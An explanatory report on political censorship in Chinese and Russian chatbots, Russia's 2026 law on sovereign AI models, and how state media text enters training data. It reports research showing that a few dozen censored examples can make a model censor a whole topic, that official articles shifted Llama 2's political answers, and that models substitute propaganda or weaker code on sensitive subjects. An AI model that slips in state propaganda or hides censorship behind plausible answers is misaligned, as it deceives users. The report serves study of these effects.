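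Asking the same model the same question through two services gives cleaner evidence of a filter. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on company reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through the API of its Chinese developer, Moonshot, but answered all 20 through NanoGPT, a reseller. Eight of the refusals concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing political. Since the model was the same, a filter on Moonshot's side must have caused the refusals. Tests through a reseller can therefore miss censorship that Moonshot's own customers encounter.

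In the public chatbot apps, filters also act on text the model has already written. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* examined the data passing between the apps and their servers. According to a summary by the website Conference Intel, the services sent nearly complete answers to the user's device and then hid them. They also sent search results from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, which China blocks.

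### Censorship learned in training

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, running without the company's filters, still censored its answers. The researchers collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 would not answer properly, excluding any that American models also treated as unsafe.

Only 2.7% of the responses DeepSeek's R1 gave to these questions were outright refusals. The other 97.3% were formulaic passages praising China or its policies, which R1 produced without its usual reasoning. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. In a further test with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects.

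This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, who found that R1 said something about nearly every topic, but the studies measured different things. Naseh and colleagues chose their 10,000 questions because R1 censored them, so the set cannot show how often R1 censors questions in general. Qiu and colleagues counted any answer that mentioned the topic, which would include a paragraph of official praise.

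DeepSeek-V3, the general model from which DeepSeek built R1, censored only 13% of the same questions. DeepSeek therefore probably added most of R1's censorship in later training. Such training can require very few censored examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of reasoning plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan, and it then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell, but it also began to censor other sensitive subjects.

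A model trained on a censored model's output does not necessarily inherit the censorship. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's output, and these censored at most 0.3% of the questions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a similar result for a newer model. The American company CTGT trained a model on output from DeepSeek V4 Flash. V4 Flash had answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was. CTGT tested one pair of models on 152 pairs of prompts, and it has an interest in the result because it sells distilled models. In both cases, the likely explanation is that training examples about mathematics or finance contain few censored answers to copy, though neither study establishes this.

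Others have further trained R1 so that it answers political questions, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes.

A model can also pick up an unintended slant by learning from text that has already been censored. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this censorship bias in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. They built a classifier that tells censored Chinese text from uncensored text with 91% accuracy, and used it to examine models' answers. According to a summary by Lantern, they trained the classifier on Baidu's encyclopedia and the Chinese Wikipedia, then compared answers to the same prompts in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, the latter being the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The answers to the Simplified prompts were more neutral and less opinionated.

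All seven models tested were American and all showed some bias, so this effect can arise without Chinese law or a Chinese developer. Chinese models presumably show it too, which makes it harder to tell how much of their behaviour is deliberate.

### Does the language of the question matter?

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests how often models' answers match the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as four American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test used 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

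The ratio makes the gap sound larger than the underlying percentages do. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The government also had a stake in the outcome, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". Still, the academic studies found a difference in the same direction.

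Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI assessed Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 in July 2026, but only for its ability to carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

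A benchmark about Taiwan appears to show the reverse pattern. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten prompts, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in both Traditional Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided phrases such as "inalienable part". DeepSeek Chat passed five prompts in Chinese and one in English, which Ko takes as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners.

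That conclusion rests on four prompts. If language made no difference, all four would still lean the same way one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴), although Ko's approximate formula gives a probability below 5%. Traditional Chinese may also suggest that the user is Taiwanese, and Ko did not test Simplified Chinese.

All six Chinese models failed Ko's benchmark, as did nine of the eleven others. Passing required full marks in both languages. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero in both, while the best Chinese model, MiniMax M2, scored the same as the American Grok 3. Qwen3 Max returned an API error for some questions, including the date of Taiwan's National Day, which points to a filter. It answered others with the Communist Party's stock phrases, which could come from training.

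### The same request in Beijing and Atlanta

Comparisons between Chinese and American models depend on which models the auditor picks. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese models were more cautious than American ones about politically harmful requests in particular. This extra caution amounted to 18 percentage points, but it disappeared when they excluded two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. They therefore varied the question while keeping the model the same.

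Researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the English requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in the invented country. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

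The researchers also varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to express an opinion, and whether the user supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three settings, were:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

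Whether a request involved organising affected refusals more than the opinion it expressed. The models refused users who wanted to rally support for the government more often than users who wanted to criticise it on their own. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but delete posts that could bring people together. The models were less discriminating, since they also refused 42% of requests that merely expressed opposition. Three of the four could tell these requests from calls to organise about 95% of the time when asked to classify them, so an inability to distinguish the two doesn't explain the refusals. The developers' fear of penalties might.

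American models showed a similar but much weaker pattern, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. They may have refused because organising a petition in China could endanger the user. That danger could also explain some of the Chinese models' caution, but it can hardly explain a gap of 62 points.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between China and abroad shrank to about 20 percentage points. Deflections, such as heavily hedged help or a referral to official channels, rose from 2% of answers to 23%. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap again, but it stays smaller than in English. China's limit on refusals may explain part of the shift, since the regulator is most likely to look at answers in Chinese. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they describe their coding of the Chinese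 answers as preliminary.

Newer models show the same mixture of training and filtering. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help with influence campaigns, compared their responses to ordinary political claims and to claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the ordinary prompts and 18% of the China-critical ones. The drop was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, but less than 10 for ten of the 19 models. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi K3 could respond, so a filter accounts for part of that model's drop.

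### When the question is not about China

Censorship also spoils answers on other subjects. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, from cuisine to press freedom. A question about Australia's view of the international order led Kimi K2.5 to praise the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Such diversions depended on the topic and hardly at all on the country. On the ten most sensitive topics, Chinese content displaced much of the answer in 24% of English responses and 59% of Mandarin ones:

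| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

All four companies work under the same law, so the differences between them suggest that each developer has considerable room to decide how its model complies. CEIAS's experiment was limited because it asked each question only once in each language, used another language model to score the answers, and accessed the models through a reseller that may have added its own instructions. The jump for GLM-5 is still too large for chance alone to explain, and an English-only audit would have found almost no censorship in that model.

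Of 160 answers about Taiwan, 81% showed heavy censorship, even on harmless subjects. When CEIAS asked Qwen about Taiwan's national cuisine, the answer began by stating that Taiwan belongs to China.

When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because an inscription near the site praises Mao Zedong.

Censorship may also make the code these models write less secure. CEIAS reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found insecure code in about 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programming answers. When a prompt mentioned a sensitive subject, such as the program's intended use in Tibet, the likelihood of serious flaws rose by up to half, though the programming task itself was not political. A programmer would have no reason to connect such a flaw with censorship.

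## Russian chatbots and the 2026 law on sovereign models

Russian chatbots were avoiding political questions before Russia had any law on AI models. In 2024, officials complained that Alice from Yandex and Marusia from the internet company VK dodged questions about the war in Ukraine. Developers have an obvious reason to make a chatbot change the subject, because Russians have risked prison since March 2022 for spreading "false information" about the army. But the officials evidently expected the chatbots to give the state's view.

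### Fourteen models and 2,371 political figures

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models and found that evasion was common in the Russian ones. The two Russian models were GigaChat, from the state-controlled Sberbank, and Yandex's YandexGPT. Three others were Chinese and nine were Western, counting Google's Gemini twice, once with its usual safety filters and once with most of them off.

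The researchers asked the models about 2,371 politicians, diplomats, soldiers and activists, always with the words "Tell me about" and the person's name. They asked in as many of the UN's six official languages as each model supported. Another language model compared each of the 156,486 answers with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. About 5,200 answers (3.3%) were refusals.

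GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often when asked about people from Russia. If lack of knowledge were the only cause, the pattern should have been the reverse, because Russian companies train on a lot of Russian text that often mentions Russian politicians. Lack of knowledge may still explain why YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish.

Both Russian models often refused quite different questions in the same words, which suggests that a filter replaces the model's answer with a prepared text. When the researchers asked YandexGPT in Russian about Hunter Biden, son of the former American president, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page. This sends the user to ordinary search results, which are subject to blocking and delisting. YandexGPT also gave many refusals in varying words, which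 are more likely to come from training.

A chatbot's greater caution about its own country doesn't prove that the government ordered it. Gemini with its usual filters most often refused to answer questions about people from the United States and other developed countries, although no American law required it to. Companies avoid controversy where their customers and critics live. In Russia, fear of the law and ordinary commercial caution both make a developer more careful, and refusal rates can't distinguish between the two.

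To measure soft censorship, Noels and colleagues had a separate model check whether each answer linked the person to certain crimes, or to progress or harm in human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a point, its absence from another model's answer counted as soft censorship. YandexGPT left out such points more often than most models, as did Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and Anthropic's Claude. All three tend to give short answers, which have less room for every accusation.

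The researchers worried that their mostly Western panel might make other models look evasive. The 80% rule can also hide censorship. When all 14 models answered, omitting a fact counted only if at least 12 models mentioned it (0.8 × 14 = 11.2). An accusation that only the two Russian models left out would just qualify, but if DeepSeek left it out too, the omission would not count for any model. The method is therefore weakest on subjects that Russian and Chinese companies both avoid.

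### Seven claims about the war

Russians mostly use Yandex's models, such as YandexGPT, through the chatbot Alice rather than the developer interface that researchers use. In January 2026 the research project Policy Genome put seven claims about the war in Ukraine to Alice and five other chatbots in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and collected 126 answers. Alice endorsed the Kremlin's claims in six of its seven Russian answers and mostly refused to answer in English.

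Seven answers allow only a rough estimate. Even if the claims were a random sample of everything the Kremlin says about the war, six out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 42% and almost 100%. The sample was probably not random, since an auditor tends to pick well-known claims that are clearly false. The audit also collected only one answer per chatbot, claim and language, so it can't show how much Alice's answers vary between attempts. A chatbot that endorsed such claims half the time would still endorse at least six of seven in one audit out of 16.

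The contrast between Russian and English is more informative because the claims were the same in both languages, though it too rests on a handful of answers. It has several possible explanations. Yandex may have trained Alice to repeat official positions in Russian and left refusal as the safe default in English, which few of its customers use. Alice may also take its Russian answers from the web, where blocking has removed independent sites from Yandex's results and pro-Kremlin blogs have ranked high. In that case, it could endorse a Kremlin claim without any special training.

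The complaints of 2024, the refusals that Noels and colleagues measured and the endorsements of 2026 suggest that Russian chatbots moved from hard to soft censorship. But one study used questions about politicians and the other used questions about disputed claims, and Yandex launched a new version of its chatbot, Alice, between the two. Putting the same questions to successive versions of Alice would be a better test of whether censorship changed in this way.

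Vladimir Putin signed the new AI law six months after the Policy Genome audit, so the law cannot have caused this behaviour. But it could make the behaviour more systematic by giving companies a financial reason to show the state how their models answer.

### How a general AI law became a narrow one

The government published the first draft of the law in March 2026. It covered the whole field of AI, including the rights of individuals and the duties of everyone from model developers to the companies that use their products. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) says that lawyers and businesses criticised the draft heavily, and that different interest groups seemed to have written separate parts of it. A presidential council on civil legislation also criticised it, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*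 (2026).

CNews reported on 22 June, citing the newspaper Izvestia, that the government had dropped a proposed ban on foreign models and would not require every information system in the country to use Russian ones. The article gives no detailed reason, but a ban would probably have disrupted existing services. DeepSeek was already the second most used AI service in Russia, and several Russian companies had built their own models on Chinese ones.

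The new bill covered only large models and state support for them. Parliament's lower house passed it in all three readings within two days, and on 26 July Putin signed it as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. It has 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to government decrees.

Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the final text does not forbid foreign chatbots, but they advise companies to be careful when using them. Typing a customer's details into a foreign chatbot may count as sending personal data abroad, which a company must report to Roskomnadzor. An older law also requires companies to collect Russians' personal data first in a database inside Russia.

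The law applies to "large foundation models", which must have at least one billion parameters, be usable for many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. The size threshold is low. A model with a billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up half a gigabyte and can run on a phone, while a recent version of GigaChat has 702 billion. The European Union mainly uses the amount of computation spent on training. Its guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose and presume a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A parameter count is a cruder measure but much easier for a regulator to check.

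### Sovereign and national models

From 1 March 2027, a Russian company will be able to apply for "sovereign" or "national" status for its model. The comparison below is based on a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

| Condition | Sovereign | National |
|---|---|---|
| Developer under Russian control | Yes | Yes |
| Answers generated and data stored in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Yes | Yes |
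| Check against Russian law and "traditional" values | Yes | Yes |
| Russian developer's role | Controls every stage | Determines and changes the "essential characteristics" |
| Foreign components | No | Yes, under an open-source licence |
| Developer can repeat the whole process, including training | Yes | Not required |

Russian control means that the state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens without a second nationality hold more than half of the votes. Sberbank meets this condition. Yandex has no controlling shareholder, so it may have to show that its qualifying owners together hold a majority. The definition that the law firm Firm.One (2026) quotes seems to allow this, because it includes joint control by several such people or bodies.

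Only models with one of these statuses qualify for state support under the law. This support may include money, property and guarantees. Developers of these models also get a say in ethical rules and AI policy, and they may train on copyrighted works without the owner's permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely available online. According to Kommersant, the digital ministry also wants to give them access to state data for training.

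The most valuable benefit may be a protected market, because the government can decide where organisations must use only sovereign or national models. State information systems are the obvious candidates. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, reported in June that the models should go first into important parts of the country's critical infrastructure.

Developers with a status must keep the model secure, write rules for its use and document its limits. The authorities have not yet set any penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

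The statuses are voluntary. A Russian company can launch a public chatbot without either, whereas a Chinese company must first complete a filing with the regulator. Yandex could therefore keep Alice outside the scheme and avoid the values check. This seems unlikely if Yandex wants state customers, because training and maintaining a separate model for them would cost more than using a single model that has passed the state's check. With a single model, Alice's ordinary users would get the same answers as officials.

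### How to test a model for values

The law doesn't specify how to check a model's values. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists the values, which include patriotism, mercy, a strong family and "historical memory". Historical memory is more contentious than mercy, since it can cover almost any disagreement about the Soviet past or the present war.

Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing the business daily Vedomosti, describe an August 2026 plan to turn the list, with the industry's help, into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The digital ministry was drafting the procedure with the FSB, Russia's security service, and FSTEC, the agency for technical security and export control. Developers would disclose the model's architecture and filters. Accredited laboratories would question the model and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would decide.

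Laboratories' attempts to get around the safeguards would, like China's tests of unfiltered output, push developers to train the official version of events into the model. A model with an added filter may fail if a laboratory bypasses the filter and the model then describes the killings in Bucha accurately.

The ministry published its draft rules for comment on 27 November. In the version that Sostav describes, only the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences tests models, checking whether they fit Russian law and the "cultural context". The developer then applies to the ministry, which examines the documents and sends them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission on digital development makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a public register.

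Under the August plan, the ministry would have made the final decision. A government commission now makes it, and the security agencies have an explicit say beforehand, so a developer could satisfy the institute and still be turned down. Much depends on details that neither Sostav's account nor that of Kuteynikov and Popovets gives, such as the number of questions, the pass mark and whether there is a limit on refusals, as in the Chinese standard. Without such a limit, a model could pass by declining every question about the war, even though officials complained about such refusals in 2024.

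### Dates, decrees and the exemption until 2032

The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The two statuses, the developers' duties, the copyright exception, the government's power to reserve sectors for Russian models and the rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect on 1 March 2027. News reports have described the labelling rules inconsistently. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) calls the labels compulsory, but the law firms that analysed the text say that users may add a label and that companies only have to make labelling possible. According to sl.legal, owners of large models must ensure that a warning can be embedded in the files their models generate, and owners of sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people add a warning to what they post.

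The decrees that would implement the scheme were still drafts at the end of November, but the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, expected Russia to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027, according to the magazine Profile. Shadaev wants such models to have priority in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure. That schedule is tight if a single institute has to test every model first. An expert told the radio station Business FM that bureaucratic obstacles could slow the development of Russian models.

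If the government reserves a sector, a system in that sector that already uses a large model on 1 March 2027 may keep the model until 1 September 2032, provided that the system processes and stores its data in Russia.

This exemption probably favours Chinese models over American ones. A hospital would meet the condition if it ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek on a server in Moscow, but not if it sent its questions to ChatGPT's servers abroad. Many of the best Chinese models can be downloaded, unlike the strongest American ones. The exemption also gives organisations a reason to install a model before March, since those that wait may have to choose from the ministry's register.

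### Would a chatbot built on Qwen qualify?

A company in Kazan could download Qwen-2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, train it further on Russian text and offer the result as a chatbot. This is realistic because, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets, Yandex used the same weights to build YandexGPT 5 Pro.

The law covers the model, which is 32 times the minimum size. It also treats the company as a developer, because the definition includes firms that modify a model. The assumptions here are that Russian citizens own the company, the chatbot runs in a Russian-owned data centre in Russia and the model passes the values check.

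The chatbot still cannot count as sovereign, because the developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of the process and be able to repeat all of it, including training. Alibaba did the original training and published the finished parameters without the text it used, so nobody in Kazan could repeat that work, even with enough computers.

A model qualifies for national status only if its foreign components have an open-source licence. Alibaba released the 32-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but the 72-billion-parameter version under its own licence, which restricts services with very large audiences. The law might therefore treat two sizes of the same model differently.

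The harder condition is that the Russian company must determine and change the model's "essential characteristics", such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters. If "determine" means choosing them originally, the Kazan company fails, because Alibaba designed the structure. If it means being free to change them, the company passes. The ministry's November draft supports the second reading, because it requires the developer to control these characteristics and to be able to train the model further without restriction, including changing what it does. Anyone with the weights and a suitable licence can do that.

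CNews adds that national models may be based on foreign open models but must be trained in Russia. Alibaba trained its model outside Russia, so the company's own further training would have to meet this requirement. It presumably does, because otherwise the permission to use foreign models would be almost useless.

The chatbot would therefore probably qualify as national. The answer changes with how much of the work the company does itself:

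| What the company does with Qwen | Sovereign? | National? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends users' questions to Alibaba's servers in China | No | No |
| Runs the unchanged weights in Russia | No | Probably not |
| Trains the weights further in Russia | No | Probably |
| Copies only the published design and trains new parameters from scratch in Russia | Probably | Not needed |

The last row roughly matches Sberbank's description of GigaChat. The bank says it trains the model from scratch, on an architecture its engineers modelled on DeepSeek's, and the latest version also borrows a technique from Qwen. Any engineer can reuse a published design, and Sberbank could repeat the training itself. GigaChat is therefore a likely candidate for one of the minister's two sovereign models, although the final decrees could still define "essential characteristics" more strictly.

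### Chinese weights and foreign chips

Few other Russian models could qualify as sovereign. Like Yandex, the online bank T-Bank built its T-Pro and T-Lite models on Qwen, as did the mobile operator MTS with its Cotype models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) concludes that Russia has "next to nothing" in sovereign AI. That is too harsh if Sberbank's account of how it trained its models is accurate, but it is close to the truth for the other large developers.

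Building on Qwen avoids most of the computing needed to train a model. Alibaba trained the Qwen 2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. If the company in Kazan trains its copy on another 100 billion tokens of Russian text, it does about 1/180 of that work. To make a sovereign model of the same size and quality, it would have to do all of the work itself, and its model would probably still be behind Alibaba's newest release. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets, the leading Russian models rank well outside the top ten on Russian-language leaderboards, even though they are built on Chinese models.

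National status eases this conflict between control and capability. A company can keep using a Chinese foundation model, while the state still gets Russian owners, Russian data centres and a check on the answers. That may be enough for a government mainly concerned with what chatbots say about the war. The conflict would return if the government reserved important sectors for sovereign models, as the law allows. Hospitals and ministries would then have to use the few models that Russian companies trained from scratch, even if a national model answered better.

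A Russian company that builds on Qwen depends on Alibaba's future decisions. It can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but if Alibaba stops publishing new ones, the company cannot produce the next generation by itself. The condition that a sovereign model's training be repeatable addresses this risk, so it has a practical purpose beyond national pride.

A further risk is that models built on Chinese weights inherit Chinese censorship. Noels and colleagues note that the Russian models, like DeepSeek and Qwen, tended to refuse questions about Chinese political figures more often. This doesn't show that the Russian models inherited the censorship, because the researchers tested YandexGPT 4 Lite, and the version known to contain Qwen weights is YandexGPT 5 Pro. Still, DeepSeek's downloadable R1 kept its censorship when researchers ran it without the company's filters. Further training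 can remove this censorship, but Russia's values check gives developers no obvious reason to do it.

The law may also reduce the number of competing AI developers. In August CNews reported that many AI companies would fail to meet the criteria for national status. Sberbank, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS dominate large-model development, and all depend on state licences, contracts or goodwill. Firm.One warns that companies with such a status may face antitrust claims, because training a large model is expensive and the state may give them protected markets. A separate bill would make AI development a "strategic" activity, so foreign investors would need approval for some deals. Firm.One thinks the wording could even cover companies that only use AI components in their products.

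Russian developers can replace foreign weights more easily than foreign chips. Western export controls prevent Russia from legally buying the most advanced processors, and Russian designs are years away. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets, developers use Chinese chips and Western ones bought before the controls or smuggled in through other countries. Any training computers that Yandex lost in the October drone strikes would therefore be hard to replace. The conditions for sovereign status do not cover chips, so a model can legally qualify even if it was trained entirely on foreign processors.

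## How state media reach foreign language models

China and Russia can influence the text used to train ChatGPT and Claude, though they cannot order the American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to change how these models talk about politics. The companies train their models on text from the open web, and governments write some of that text and decide who else may write. Text from state media is easy to collect because there is a lot of it, in many languages and usually without a paywall.

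State media text can reach a foreign chatbot through its training data or through a web search. The chatbot usually cites pages it finds by searching, but the user sees no source for text it learned in training. Training takes months, whereas a search can pick up an article soon after it appears.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state and public media in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models. The study classified the outlets as independent, such as the BBC, or controlled, such as the Russian broadcaster RT. Controlled outlets' share of these English articles rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the latest increase came after mid-2024, when independent publishers blocked the programs that collect training text.

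The 93% refers only to pages from state and public media, which together made up 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. The controlled outlets' share of all English pages therefore rose slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while the independent outlets' share fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

State media make up a far larger share of the web in small languages than in large ones. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese. Some of the Uyghur text may not come from Beijing, because the list of outlets includes the American-funded Radio Free Asia.

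### Official text in an open training set

The most detailed evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature* in May. The first five concern China, where researchers can identify official text unusually well. The team counted two groups of texts as state-coordinated media: 530,694 Party and commercial newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

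In the first study, the researchers compared these articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set made from web pages. They counted a document as a match if the number of five-word sequences it shared with an official article reached the level at which human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and near the average among documents about football and the weather.

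Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber pages from the Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference, because it counts copies of government articles on any site but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also counted copies of Wikipedia text on other sites, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. This probably explains why Li, Haider and colleagues found so little state media in Chinese, since they counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. Their figure of 0.2% is almost exactly 12% of 1.64%, though the two teams used different collections and the match may be a coincidence. Most official text evidently reaches the training data through other websites that reprint it, so a developer who excluded every state outlet would still collect most of it.

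Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could complete text from the official articles. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of those articles, gave each model the first ten words of each and asked for the rest. Depending on the model, between 3% and almost 10% of the completions nearly matched the original, rates at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

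A model might complete a stock phrase correctly just because the ending is easy to guess. The researchers checked for this and found that the official phrases were, if anything, less predictable than the others. The official phrases were therefore very likely in the models' training data, but this doesn't mean that they influenced the views expressed in the models' answers.

### Training Llama 2 on official articles

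The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Training a large model twice, with and without official articles, would be the ideal experiment, but it would cost too much. Waight and colleagues instead continued training Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that had seen very little Chinese text.

Researchers trained three versions of Llama 2 on additional text. The first was trained on government-scripted articles, the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and the third on random Chinese web pages that matched no official text. All three then received the same instruction-following training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether that version's answer or the original Llama 2's was more favourable to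 the Chinese government. If the additional training had no effect, each would be judged more favourable about half the time.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state media and random web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, each version was asked whether China is an autocracy. The one trained on random web pages answered that it was, as the original model had. The one trained on unscripted state media answered that it was not and described a mixed system, while the one trained on scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

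Because the researchers changed only the training text, the results show that official text can cause a model to shift, and that the government's own wording has more effect than ordinary state news about similar events. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which share some characters or word fragments with Chinese.

The size of the effect may be quite different in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the official articles last, and later training data tends to influence models more. It had also been trained on little other Chinese text to offset them, whereas commercial models are trained on a great deal. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer Meta model, but these differences remain. The 80% figure measures how often the new answer was more favourable, not by how much, so it could reflect slight changes in tone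 as well as reversals of opinion.

### Asking in Chinese and in English

If official text also influences commercial models, its influence should be most visible in the language it was written in. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so greater politeness in Chinese doesn't explain the result.

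When a model instead of people judged the answers, it rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China for 68.8% of the questions with Claude Sonnet and 88.2% with the larger Claude Opus. The shares were 72.6% with GPT-3.5 and 84% with the larger GPT-4o. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not about Britain or the United States.

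The fifth study repeated the test with real people's questions about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found much the same result. In the logs, half of the political requests in Chinese were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work, and only 30% were for information or an opinion. Some of this writing presumably ends up online, where it may in turn become training data.

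These two studies show that the language of the question changes the answer, but they can't show that state-coordinated media are the reason. Chinese people who write online may view their government more favourably than English speakers do, even when they aren't following a government script, and censorship silences many who don't. In the Llama experiment, random Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to the Chinese government. The state's influence could therefore be partly indirect, through what its citizens believe and dare to write, which would be hard to separate from ordinary national loyalty.

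### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern in other countries. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Hungary and Norway, so that one state's media would dominate the text in that language. They asked four commercial models almost 5,000 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

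In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than those in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The result also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for the comparison instead of English.

This is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways, such as income and the amount of text in their languages, and any of these could affect the answers. Russia isn't among the 37 countries, presumably because too many Russian speakers live abroad, so the study provides no direct evidence about Russian state media.

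Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that media control best explains all their results. Their argument is strongest for China, where an experiment links state media text to models' answers, and weaker on the size of the effect in commercial models, which nobody outside the companies can measure. The researchers believe the influence so far has been unintentional, but worry that governments will now try to influence models deliberately.

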